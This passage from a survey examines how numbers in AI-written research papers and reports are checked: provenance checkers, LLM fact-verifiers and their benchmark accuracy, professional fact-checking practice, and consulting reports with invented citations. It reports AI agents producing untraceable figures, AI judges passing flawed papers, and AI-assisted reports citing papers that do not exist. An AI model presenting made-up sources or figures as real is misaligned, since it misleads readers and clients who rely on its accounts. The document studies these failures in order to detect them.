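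*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a paper from the World Bank, proposes that a language model attach each number it writes to a structured record of the claim. The software that displays the answer compares the number with the data and marks it as verified only if it passes. Here also, a number without a mark should be read as uncertain rather than wrong.

The low recall also makes it hard to compare agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers, which contained 14,577 numbers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in their labelled sample the checker found about half of GPT-5.6 Sol's traceable numbers and about half of the other agents' combined.

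That can't be the whole explanation. If the checker found only half of an agent's traceable numbers, it could certify little more than half of all the agent's numbers, even if every one were traceable. It certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, so it must have found a much larger share of the traceable ones. The labelled sample wouldn't show this difference between agents, because the researchers chose it so that about 40% of its numbers were certified. GPT-6 Astra's results may therefore be more traceable, better labelled, or both. Its average also comes from only four papers, which contain 113 numbers in total.

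The benchmark's judge passed Claude Opus 5.5's papers on about 90% of the integrity criteria, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge had two or three criteria per paper about numbers, so it may have examined only a few headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers themselves. Some could be traced but were in crowded sentences, while others appeared in no file, apparently because the agent had calculated them as it wrote.

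### Two judges, two pass rates

Whether a whole paper passes depends heavily on which language model judges it. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra passed six of the 30 papers, and the second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12. They agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven and GPT passed one.

Some of these disagreements may be due to chance, because Claude graded 26 of the 30 papers only once. *Into the Unknown* had both models grade 52 papers four times each, and Claude gave the same integrity verdict all four times for only 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT. But random changes should go in both directions, and seven of the eight disagreements went the same way, so Claude is probably also more lenient. The researchers didn't have a person settle the disputed cases, so nobody knows which judge was closer to the truth.

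### Recording where a number came from

Tracing a number to its calculation is much easier if the agent's software records the link when the agent writes the number. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes a system that does this. A reader can follow a number in the results section to a table, then to the output file behind the table, then to the lines of code that produced the file.

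*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a log that agents can add to but never overwrite. If an agent revises a claim or drops a result, the earlier version remains in the log. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that the proposal includes a program for comparing a paper's numbers with such a log, but that nobody has built it yet.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system whose agents must name a source for each number in their reports. The software accepts a number if it appears in the named output of an approved analysis tool or in the user's request, or if the agent gives its location in a published paper. It doesn't check numbers from papers against the text, because extracting text from PDFs is unreliable.

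A number is far less likely to match by coincidence when the software searches one named output instead of every file. But Zhou acknowledges that the software doesn't check whether the number came from the right place in that output. If a tool returns a mean and a standard deviation together, an agent could still report one as the other.

A number can also be wrong when the record of how it was calculated is perfect. Zhou's agents repeated a published study of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole and its companion star. All 14 results were within three standard errors of the published ones, but the ten that measured the strength of polarization (the degree to which the X-rays vibrate in one preferred direction) were all lower. One was 3.37%, compared with a published 4.01%. The agents noticed the pattern but didn't find its cause. A related study traced it to how the analysis weighted the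 detected X-rays. A reader who knew which tool produced the 3.37% still wouldn't have known that this choice mattered.

A checker may have to repeat a calculation to find a fault in it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists several faults, including errors of unit or magnitude, that a checker can detect only by recalculating a number from the agent's own code and data. The study's AI judge can therefore run the code as well as read it.

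### From experiments to market reports

All the checker's results come from one benchmark of computational science papers, and the annotators were members of the research team. The final sample had only 60 usable numbers. The wider test was missing 36 papers, including many with the largest result files, where accidental matches may be more common.

The checker would also skip many of the figures in a business report because it ignores whole numbers. It wouldn't check a count of 2,854,645 shares, a company's 350 employees or the number of firms in a survey. It would miss the error in the paper that reported ten runs instead of nine.

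In a result file, each result usually has its own label, such as `half_chain_entropy_bits`, while a web page may discuss prices, costs and sales in the same paragraph. Nearly every page cited in a report on home batteries will contain "home" and "battery", so matching those words would do little to identify the right figure. Alfaqeeh and colleagues didn't test the method on web pages.

The method may suit figures that a deep-research agent calculates by running code, if the agent saves its results and the reader can get the files. But if an agent reads sales of $4.0 billion and $5.0 billion on a web page and works out the 25% increase without running code, no file will contain the 25%. The checker would mark that figure as untraced, although anyone could quickly confirm it from the two sales figures.

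## How well do language models check the claims in a long report?

Many figures in a long report have no citation to audit and no agent files for tracing the calculation. An LLM verifier with a search engine can look for evidence on any claim, including uncited ones such as the fund's return of 30.2% a year in the home-battery passage. In a test on AI-written research reports, the best such verifier gave the right verdict on 87% of sentences but accepted about one in five of the unsupported ones.

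### From report to score

Most automatic checkers follow the same procedure. A language model splits the report into single claims and rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with a company's name. The checker then looks for evidence, either on the web or in the cited sources, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Finally, a program combines the verdicts, usually by calculating the share of claims that are supported.

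FActScore (2023) does this for biographies written by language models, using Wikipedia as the evidence. SAFE (2024) uses Google instead. For each fact, a language model runs several searches in turn and judges the fact from the short extracts in the search results. VeriScore (2024) leaves out statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions, and checks the rest in a single pass.

### What splitting can remove

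Carelessly splitting a sentence into separate claims can change what its numbers mean. Suppose a report says that "at the end of 2023, 8% of Austrian homes with solar panels had a battery, and installers expect 15% by 2027". A model might split this into "8% of Austrian homes had a battery" and "installers expect 15%". The first claim omits the date and the restriction to homes with solar panels, so it is false although the report was right. The second is too vague to check. If the verifier then finds that only 2% of all Austrian homes have a battery, it will wrongly mark the report as inaccurate because of an error that the splitting introduced.

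Splitting can also hide a real error. If the report wrongly applies the 8% to all homes and the split leaves only "8% had a battery", the verifier can match it to the survey and pass it.

Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging whole sentences, with the full report as context. A sentence fails if any part of it is contradicted or can't be confirmed. This keeps figures together with their dates and denominators, but when a sentence with three figures fails, an editor can't tell from the result which figure to fix.

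Checking whole sentences instead of single claims also changes the error rate. If every sentence contained three claims and each had an independent 10% chance of failing, about 27% of sentences would fail. Huang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the sentences in their test were unsupported, not counting those with planted errors, so the rate per claim could be much lower. They deliberately sampled important or risky sentences, so an ordinary sentence probably fails less often.

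### A verifier that searches in rounds

The verifier DeepFact-Eval checks a sentence by first reading the whole report to work out what the sentence means. It then writes several different search queries, runs them on Google and summarises the documents it finds. Next, it writes follow-up questions for each document to recover details that the summary left out. If there is still too little evidence and the budget allows, it starts another round. Otherwise, it gives a verdict with written reasons.

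The follow-up questions are useful for checking numbers. If a summary of the installers' survey included only the 12% fall in costs, the verifier would have to go back to the document to learn which costs fell.

Huang and colleagues compared DeepFact-Eval with older checkers on 621 sentences from 15 reports in fields such as public health and environmental engineering. They had planted errors in 120 of them. The fourth column below is a rough calculation from the published accuracy, precision and recall. All the checkers used GPT-4.1 except the one in the last row.

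| Checker | Accuracy | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences caught | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | about 77% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 80% | negligible |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 22% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten at a time | 76.3% | 89% | about 56% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 75% | $1.16 |
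| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 80% | not given |

About 60% of the sentences were supported, so a program that accepted every sentence would have been more accurate than SAFE or VeriScore. Both judge from snippets and tend to label a sentence "unsupported" when the search finds nothing useful. They catch most of the errors, but only because they reject most sentences, including most of the correct ones.

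DeepFact-Eval's accuracy is 27.5 points higher than SAFE's entirely because it accepts correct sentences that SAFE rejects, not because it catches more errors. Its 14.3-point lead over GPT Researcher comes from catching errors that GPT Researcher misses. When used as a verifier, GPT Researcher accepts almost every sentence, even if the pages it finds merely discuss the same topic. A buyer comparing only accuracy would miss this difference.

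The cheaper version of DeepFact-Eval, which checks ten related claims together, catches about 56% of errors, down from about 75% for the full version. Accuracy falls by only seven points, almost entirely because of these missed errors, and Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor.

DeepFact-Eval had an advantage in this test. Experts had revised the benchmark's labels over three rounds in response to objections from AI agents, and in two of those rounds the agent was a version of DeepFact-Eval. The experts accepted an objection only if its evidence was better, but the labels may favour the kind of evidence DeepFact-Eval finds. On two older benchmarks, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. The researchers then reviewed the disagreements and raised their estimates of its accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. They didn't review the cases where DeepFact-Eval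 and the label agreed, so they could find mistakes in the labels but not mistakes that both had made.

The full version is also expensive. It reads about 517,000 tokens to check each sentence, roughly twice what Google gives as typical for researching an entire report. Each check costs $1.16, so checking 150 sentences would cost $174, while writing the report costs one to three dollars.

### Nine systems and 900 reports

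*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to check 900 reports, 100 from each of nine commercial systems, written between August and November 2025. The checker divides a report into passages and picks out the main checkable statements, especially those with numbers, dates, events or names. It searches the web for up to 30 turns and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The checker doesn't need a citation, so it could check the fund's 30.2%.

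The table shows five of the nine systems, including the best and the worst.

| System | Statements checked per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 58 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 87 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46 | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Deep Research | 57 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 61 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

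For every system, the checker labelled more statements unknown than wrong. A strict checker will label more statements unknown than a lenient one in the same reports, so the share labelled right depends partly on the checker. The share labelled wrong, between 4% and 15%, is better evidence of error, though that label also covers statements that are only partly wrong.

Perplexity came last here but had the highest citation accuracy of the four agents that Du and colleagues compared. Both results could be correct, because Du and colleagues left out sentences without citations and didn't check whether the cited page was right.

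To test the checker, four experts labelled 80 statements. The checker agreed with them on 73%, counting "wrong" and "unknown" as the same verdict. Another expert then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and sided with the checker in 14. If the checker was also right wherever it agreed with the four experts, it was right about 90% of the time overall. But nobody reviewed those agreements, and the expert who reviewed the disagreements had help from a language model, GPT-5.2.

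In one of the 14 cases, a report stated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model with 2,788M hours of computing on its chips. The original paper gives 2.788M. The human annotators accepted the sentence, but the checker flagged the figure as a thousand times too large.

Wang and colleagues also publish verdicts in which the checker made a mistake much like error (d), the misattributed 12%. One report said that China produces two-thirds of the world's consumer electronics. The checker called this wrong because a consultancy put China's share at 42%, but that figure is a share of exports. A country's share of production can be larger than its share of exports, so this evidence doesn't refute the claim, though the claim may still be false.

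In another case, a report said that 27% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on science and medicine. The checker found survey results of 44% for health care and 17% for the country overall, and again answered "wrong". Neither result was for science and medicine, so the verdict should have been "unknown".

The researchers count one "unknown" verdict as a mistake, but the checker may have been right. A report put the price of a basic AI system for sorting patients by urgency at $50,000 to $200,000. The checker found several other ranges on the web. The only evidence it listed with that exact range was the "provided part", which appears to be the passage it was checking and therefore not independent evidence.

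### Finding the source of an uncited claim

Writers often cite a source once and then discuss it for several sentences. A checker that reads only sentences with citations misses the rest of the discussion. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, try to link uncited claims to their sources. Their system gives a language model the whole report but asks it to extract claims from only 20 sentences at a time, so that it has the full context without having to extract every claim at once. For a claim without a citation, the model identifies the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the claim inherits that sentence's citation.

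Suppose a report cites the installers' survey for the 12% and says in the next sentence that "this was twice the fall of the previous year". The system would check the second sentence against the survey as well. It doesn't check claims that it can't link to a source, so the fund's 30.2% would go unchecked, though it would lower the report's score for how much evidence it provides.

The model extracted claims fairly well, finding 91% of the 728 that people had marked in two reports. It was less reliable at linking claims to their sources. For 131 uncited claims, about 71% of the citations it recovered were right, and it recovered about 74% of those it should have. If a link is wrong, the verifier checks the wrong page, where a correct number will probably look unsupported.

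For the verification step, two people labelled 100 claims, of which 87 were usable. The sources supported 82 of these and didn't support the other five, an error rate of about 6%, though the sample is too small for this to be more than a rough guide. The verifier version Han and colleagues chose was right on 77% of the 87 claims, while always answering "supported" would have been right on 94%.

Five errors are too few to measure how well a verifier catches them, so the researchers made more by negating supported claims or changing their numbers. On a test set with these added, the same verifier was right 88.5% of the time. The two results suggest that it detects deliberate changes fairly well but rejects too many correct claims.

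*DEER*'s claim checker costs only $0.95 per 1,000 claims because it checks many claims in one call and reads only the parts of each source that seem relevant. The complete evaluation, which also scores the writing and reasoning, costs between $0.50 and $1 per report. *DEER* publishes scores out of ten for the systems it tested, not error rates. OpenAI's agent had the highest score for information integrity, 7.14, but that score also reflects how varied and accessible its sources were, so it doesn't mean that 71% of its claims were true.

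### Numerical claims from fact-checking websites

None of these three tests reports separate scores for numerical claims. The largest collection made to test checking of such claims comes from journalism. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) presents QuanTemp++, a dataset of about 15,000 claims with quantities or dates. Fact-checkers had labelled each claim true, false or conflicting, which may mean partly true and partly false. Each claim comes with web evidence that excludes fact-checkers' own articles and anything published after the claim, because a checker working at the time wouldn't have had them.

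The researchers tested whether breaking a claim into several search queries helps. One example in their instructions is the claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by speaking at a rally in Howrah on April 6, 2021. The queries cover when Howrah voted and the rules on the "silence period" before a vote. The area voted on April 10 and the silence period is 48 hours, so he hadn't broken the rule. Neither number is in the claim, so the queries give a checker information it needs. Splitting a claim carelessly loses such information.

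The table gives F1 scores for each label, which combine precision and recall into a number from 0 to 100. The average weights the labels equally. The verdicts come from RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained on the claims.

| How the system looked for evidence | True | False | Conflicting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, only the claim | 24.7 | 79.9 | 47.4 | 50.7 |
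| Search with the whole claim | 53.4 | 81.5 | 31.0 | 55.3 |
| Search with parts chosen by GPT-3.5 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 56.6 |
| Search with queries from a small trained model | 53.6 | 81.4 | 37.0 | 57.3 |
| Search with queries based on the fact-checker's article | 45.7 | 80.8 | 50.3 | 58.9 |

Decomposition helped by only one or two points. The last row relies on the fact-checker's article, which a real system wouldn't have, so it shows what ideal queries might achieve. Conflicting claims were the hardest for every method that looks for evidence and could be used on a new claim.

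Finding evidence was only part of the problem. The ideal queries raised the share of relevant evidence among the top 100 search results from 51% to 82%, but the average score rose by less than four points. Even with the fact-checker's own article, the model averaged only 62.9. V and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble interpreting ranges, thresholds and other numbers in text.

The 2026 edition of CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, used claims from the same source and tested whether extra reasoning helps. In the task, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini writes up to 20 chains of reasoning about a claim, each ending in a verdict. The competitors' software must rank these chains and choose a final verdict.

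*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes the results of a team from Georgia Tech. The team's main system for English, which used a model trained for mathematics, scored 88.8 on false claims and 72.4 on true ones, but only 12.7 on conflicting ones. The paper gives the average as 58.98, although the three scores average 57.98. A much simpler program, which compared words, numbers and dates without using a language model, averaged 58.78 and scored 18.0 on conflicting claims.

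Splitting each claim into at most two parts made the main system worse. Its average fell to 55.8, mostly because it recognised fewer true claims. The training method may explain this, since each part kept the verdict of the whole claim. If "sales doubled and prices fell by 12%" was false only because of the prices, the system was trained to treat "sales doubled" as false too.

Sinha and Shrestha don't compare choosing among many chains of reasoning with using a single chain, so their results don't show whether the extra reasoning helped. Their best Arabic system averaged 84.9, but the Arabic test had no conflicting claims.

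These scores don't transfer directly to research reports. About 57% of the test claims in QuanTemp++ are false, because fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful. In a report where perhaps 5% of the figures are wrong, a system trained on such claims would probably flag far too many correct figures. The claims are also short public statements, while a figure in a report depends on the text around it and often has a citation. The models tested are old or small, so current ones should do better.

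The difficulty with conflicting claims is more likely to carry over. A claim with a misattributed number is also partly right.

### More reasoning, more searching or a better model

Han and colleagues directly tested whether extra reasoning helps by running GPT-5-mini at three levels of effort. In the setup they chose, accuracy on the 87 claims was 77.0% at low effort, 73.6% at medium and 77.0% at high, while the cost rose from $0.95 to $3.34 per 1,000 claims. Small differences mean little with so few claims, but there is no sign that extra reasoning improved accuracy.

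When Huang and colleagues gave GPT Researcher a larger search budget, its cost rose by more than half and its accuracy slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%. Asking detailed questions about each document helped much more. DeepFact-Eval, which does this, reached 83.4% with the same model. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 added another 3.8 points.

Newer models still accept some plausible numbers, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with misattributed numbers from agents' result files.

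### What a reader gains from automatic checking

Suppose a report has 150 figures, each in its own sentence, and 10 of them are wrong. If DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 performed as it did in its own test, it would flag about eight of the errors and about 11 correct figures. A person could then examine 19 figures instead of 150, and the other 131 would contain about two errors. With SAFE, the person would examine about 90 figures. GPT Researcher would reduce the number to about four, but eight errors would remain among the figures it didn't flag.

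The estimate assumes that the verifier does as well on numbers as on other claims, but Huang and colleagues didn't test numbers separately. It may do worse on them. FinGround, for instance, caught fewer of the wrong values that were close to the truth. The estimate may also be off because nearly half of the unsupported sentences in the DeepFact test had planted errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

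No system described here combines full coverage, low cost and high accuracy. DEER's verifier costs about a tenth of a cent per claim but skips claims that have no source in the report. DeepFact-Eval can check any sentence but costs more than a thousand times as much. DeepResearchEval checks uncited claims but selects only the main ones, so it might miss a wrong figure in a minor table.

Automatic checks aren't always consistent either. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a different verdict when it graded the same paper again. Wang and colleagues scored the quality of the reports three times and got nearly identical results, but they didn't repeat the fact-checking.

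A verifier may also share the writer's mistakes, especially if both use similar models and find the same misleading page. Some evidence comes from a test by Huang and colleagues in which one AI agent reviewed another's verdict and reasons. When the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 versions of DeepFact-Eval reviewed each other, the result was more accurate than either alone, so even two closely related verifiers don't make all the same mistakes. But a strong reviewer did little better than a weak one, because it could use only the evidence that the two agents had already found. A review is therefore unlikely to help if neither agent has found the right page. None of these studies tested whether a verifier is more lenient towards reports written by its own model.

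A verifier is therefore more useful if it shows the passage behind each verdict. An editor who saw only the label "wrong" might mistakenly replace China's two-thirds share of production with 42%. The quoted passage would show the editor that the 42% referred to exports.

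## How do professional checkers verify the numbers in a report?

Magazines, government auditors and fact-checking organisations developed ways to check figures long before deep-research agents existed. They all have someone other than the writer check the figures against the evidence. Outsiders have recently found errors in several consulting reports, some of them produced with the help of AI. Such checks would probably have caught most of those errors before publication.

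### Marking every fact

*The New Yorker* and some other magazines employ checkers, who go through an article before publication and mark every statement that could be false. They mark both a figure and the words around it. Error (d) in the home-battery passage reads "Battery prices fell by 12% over the year, according to a survey of installers". A checker would mark "battery prices", "12%", "over the year" and "a survey of installers", and would tick each one off only after confirming it.

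The writer gives the checker the notes, recordings and documents behind the article, with contact details for the people in it. For each figure, the checker looks for the primary source, where someone first recorded or published it. Suppose the writer took the 12% from a news story about the survey, and the journalist had changed "installation costs" to "prices". The writer's sentence would match the news story, so the checker would have to open the survey itself to find the mistake.

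Checkers also phone the people and organisations that an article names. An open question such as "What did your survey find about costs?" makes the person supply the figure and explain what it measured, whereas a busy person may simply say yes to "Did battery prices fall by 12%?" The AI reviewer Skepthical applies the same idea by having one model re-read a passage without seeing the number that the other models gave.

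People can misremember a number or give a flattering one, so a checker who gets a number by phone will still want to see a document that supports it.

### A link for every sentence

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checks every line of its reports. GAO's *The Rigorous Process for Producing “Fact-Based” Information* (2019) describes two steps. In "indexing", the team that wrote the draft electronically links each sentence to the evidence for it. In "referencing", an analyst who didn't work on the report opens each link, evaluates the evidence and approves or rejects the sentence.

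The referencer has to decide whether the evidence is credible and sufficient. This is a much harder test than value matching, which would accept (d).

Indexing can expose some errors before the referencer starts. An analyst indexing error (e), the claim that a fund returned exactly 30.2% a year, will find nothing to link it to. Most readers would pass over a sentence without a footnote, but a missing link is obvious in a draft where every sentence needs one.

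GAO also reviews its own quality control every year, and every three years auditors from abroad check the records to see how well the indexers and referencers did their jobs. GAO's account doesn't include an error rate, so it doesn't show how many wrong figures get through.

A referencer could approve a sentence that matches its source even though the source is wrong. A separate GAO guide, *Assessing the Reliability of Computer-Processed Data* (2009), addresses that problem. It covers everything from deciding whether data needs an assessment to how to describe its reliability in the report. An appendix has sample questions for interviews about the systems behind the data.

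GAO's general rules for evidence are in its auditing standards, the Yellow Book, which other government auditors also use. The latest edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025. It places more emphasis on the responsibility of an audit organisation's leaders for managing quality, and gives organisations until December 15, 2026 to evaluate their new quality management systems.

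### Right digits, wrong comparison

Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims by politicians and the media, often deals with figures whose digits are correct, so a statistical fact-checker has to ask what the figure counts, which period it covers and whether the comparison is fair. A referencer might ask these questions too, but they make up most of a statistical fact-checker's work.

Suppose an editor puts the 12% through all of these procedures, and the survey contains the following averages per home. The numbers are invented.

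| | Previous year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | $2,500 | $2,200 | −12% |
| Battery | $7,500 | $7,500 | 0% |
| Whole bill | $10,000 | $9,700 | −3% |
| Size of battery | 10 kWh | 12 kWh | +20% |
| Battery price per kWh | $750 | $625 | −17% |

An analyst indexes the sentence to the first row. The referencer opens the link, sees that the row is about installation and rejects the sentence. This stops the error, but the editor still has to decide what to print instead.

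The simplest correction is to say that installation costs fell by 12%. If the report needs a figure for batteries, the survey has two. The price of a battery didn't change, but last year's batteries were larger, so the price per kilowatt-hour fell by 17%. Both are correct, so a reader who saw only "battery prices" wouldn't know which one the editor meant. A homeowner might care more about the 3% fall in the total bill.

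The editor also has to check what "over the year" means. The survey compares annual averages, but a report might instead compare January with December. If installation costs were $2,500 throughout the previous year and then fell steadily from $2,500 in January to $2,200 in December, the fall from January to December would be 12%, but the annual average would fall by only 6%, from $2,500 to $2,350.

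Finally, the editor can phone the people who ran the survey and ask whether the same installers answered in both years. If cheaper installers joined the survey in the second year, the average could have fallen by 12% without any installer cutting prices.

### Two Deloitte reports with invented references

Deloitte, one of the world's four largest accounting and consulting firms, wrote a 237-page report to help the Australian government crack down on welfare. In 2025, a researcher noticed that the report cited academic papers that don't exist. Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the $290,000 fee (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

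*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) adds that the Australian report contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a service that gives companies access to OpenAI's models, and wrote that the changes didn't affect the findings or recommendations. We therefore know that Deloitte used AI, but the errors Paoli describes are in references and a quotation, not in figures.

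The same article covers a 526-page report on health care that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The provincial government released it in May 2025, and a local news outlet, the *Independent*, published its investigation of the references that November. As a magazine's checker would have done, reporters contacted researchers whom Deloitte had cited, and some said they had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing, said that a paper listing her as an author didn't exist, and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Another cited paper was missing from the database of the journal that had supposedly published it.

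Deloitte Canada replied that AI hadn't written the report but that staff had "selectively used" it to support a small number of citations. It promised corrections and stood by the report's recommendations. This admission was much narrower than the one in Australia.

In both countries, Deloitte argued that a false citation doesn't make a finding false. That is true in principle, but according to the *Independent*, Deloitte drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers. A GAO referencer would reject every sentence that depended on such a paper until the team found other evidence for it. If Deloitte only deleted the references, those conclusions would have no support. If it searched for new papers that agreed with them, it could easily overlook papers that didn't.

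### KPMG and the organisations it described

KPMG published *Redefining excellence in the age of agentic AI* in October 2025 and withdrew it in June 2026. According to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026), the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that KPMG's descriptions of how they used AI were wrong. KPMG could have found these errors before publication by phoning the four organisations.

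GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, had identified the inaccuracies and attributed them to AI. Constantin accepts this and writes that KPMG used AI to help write the report. *The Irish Times* was slightly more careful. Its headline, *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (2026), presents the use of AI as fact, but the summary includes the word "apparently". KPMG began an investigation. The four organisations' denials are good evidence that the statements were wrong, but a person could have written those statements, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding AI-written text.

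These errors were false statements about organisations, and Constantin doesn't mention any wrong figures.

### PwC's 70% and 90%

GPTZero also examined at least four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. Two of the problems it found involve numbers, according to TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*.

In one report, PwC wrote that nearly 70% of chief executives in the region expected generative AI to redefine their business landscape, and credited an internal survey. The footnote linked to an article that didn't cite any such survey. The figure is therefore unsupported, though it may still be true. If PwC ran the survey, it could settle the question by publishing the results.

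In a report on electric vehicles, PwC stated at least three times that human error causes 90% of road accidents. By TechSpot's count, it cited one study the first time, a different study another time and no source the third time. Paul Esau, an analyst at GPTZero, accepted that the figure isn't fake, but argued that no human would give three different sources for one fact within two pages. Someone who checked only whether the figure exists would find nothing wrong. A statistical fact-checker would also ask what "causes" means, since an accident can result from both a driver's mistake and a badly designed road. If the 90% includes every accident in which a driver made some mistake, it doesn't follow that better drivers or driverless cars would prevent 90% of accidents.

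TechSpot also describes a report in which PwC said that the bank JPMorgan had saved millions of dollars by automating its reviews of loan agreements. PwC's only source was a blog post by a teenager with 280 followers. The savings may be real, but the project dates from 2017, years before ChatGPT, so it is no evidence about today's chatbots. A checker who went to the bank for the primary source would have learned the date. Elsewhere, PwC cited a study of air quality in Riyadh that nobody could trace to any journal.

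The best evidence of AI use was in a cybersecurity report, where one footnote's web address contained a tracking tag naming ChatGPT. The tag strongly suggests that someone got the link from ChatGPT, but it doesn't show who wrote the sentence above the footnote. PwC Middle East replied that it takes accuracy seriously and was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". TechSpot also reports that the firm acknowledged its mistake and promised to change its policies, but the statement TechSpot quotes doesn't mention AI.

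### Wellington's 330 surplus staff

Deloitte's report for Wellington City Council, in New Zealand, is the only one of these with clearly wrong numbers at its centre. RNZ's *Deloitte report suggests Wellington City Council has 330 more staff* (2025) gave the main findings on the day of release in November 2025. Deloitte had compared the number of full-time employees per 1,000 households with a benchmark and concluded that the council had 330 too many. Removing them would cut the workforce by 18.5% and save an average of $33.9 million. The report cost $435,000. (All amounts for Wellington are presumably in New Zealand dollars.)

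The same day, the council workers' union, PSA, objected that the comparison was unfair. Wellington provides services that many other councils don't, such as social housing, and another 22,000 people come into the city each day to work. A count of households leaves those people out, although they use the city's streets and services. The union could make this argument without access to Deloitte's files. It also said Deloitte had warned in the fine print that its assumptions needed validation and that nobody should rely on them for decisions.

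Wong (2026) later reported in *Mayor* that Deloitte had counted some current employees twice by confusing them with vacant roles, and had used three-year-old employment data from the Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group. A paper for a council meeting in late August 2026 listed more mistakes. Deloitte had counted every employee at a full-time salary regardless of hours, so a half-time employee would appear to cost twice as much as they did. It had also overstated staff expenses by $21.5 million and assumed that any role with "project" in its title was a duplicate.

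The council paper gave 284 posts as a more accurate surplus, without correcting for other assumptions that might be wrong. The change from 330 to 284 shows how a small percentage error in a total can become a larger one in a difference. If 330 posts were 18.5% of the workforce, Deloitte must have counted about 1,784 posts and considered about 1,454 enough. If the whole correction of 46 posts came from the staff count, Deloitte would have overcounted the workforce by less than 3% but overstated the surplus by 16%.

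The expected saving would fall too. Saving $33.9 million on 330 posts works out to about $103,000 per post, so 284 posts would save about $29 million at the same rate. Correcting the salaries would presumably lower that further. Whether the council has 284 people too many is still unsettled, because that number depends on the benchmark the union had objected to.

A citation audit would have missed most of these errors because Deloitte calculated the figure of 330 itself. A checker would need the staff list and the calculation to find them, and would have to ask what each row represented. GAO's guide to data reliability covers this sort of problem. The council could check this way because it had its own records.

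The evidence of AI use is weak. The mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview on September 1, 2026 that AI had written "large chunks" of the report, but he didn't say which parts or how he knew. Deloitte had said the week before that it uses AI-enabled tools "where appropriate" and that a person must sign off any analysis. It stood by its conclusions. Six days after the interview, the PSA union called the document "an AI-penned report" in *Wellington City Council job cuts a short-sighted hit to the capital* (2026), extending the mayor's claim to the whole report without mentioning that it was an allegation. The errors themselves are no evidence either way, because analysts with a spreadsheet can easily count people twice or treat part-time staff as full-time.

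### What the five cases have in common

| Report | False or missing support | Wrong numbers | Who found the errors | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Invented papers and a court quotation | None reported | A researcher | Admitted |
| Deloitte, Canada | Invented papers | None identified, but cost-effectiveness conclusions relied on them | A news outlet and the researchers cited | Admitted for some citations |
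| KPMG | False descriptions of organisations | None reported | GPTZero and the organisations | Alleged by GPTZero |
| PwC Middle East | Bad footnotes and an untraceable study | 70% unsupported; 90% real but poorly sourced | GPTZero | A ChatGPT tag in one link; otherwise alleged |
| Deloitte, Wellington | Outdated staff data | Surplus staff and staff expenses | The council, at least in part | Alleged by the mayor |

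The firms admitted AI use only where the known errors were mostly in citations, and the report with the most clearly wrong numbers has the least evidence of AI use. These cases don't show that AI rarely gets numbers wrong in consulting reports. Anyone can search for a cited paper and find that it doesn't exist, but very few people outside a council can tell that a consultant has counted its staff twice. GPTZero and reporters also have good reason to check references first, because it is easy to prove that a paper was invented. Wrong numbers may therefore be common even in reports whose citations are all correct.

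Outsiders or clients found these problems after publication, in some cases many months later. These cases are weak evidence of how often firms catch errors internally, because errors fixed before publication rarely make the news.

### When no writer can answer questions

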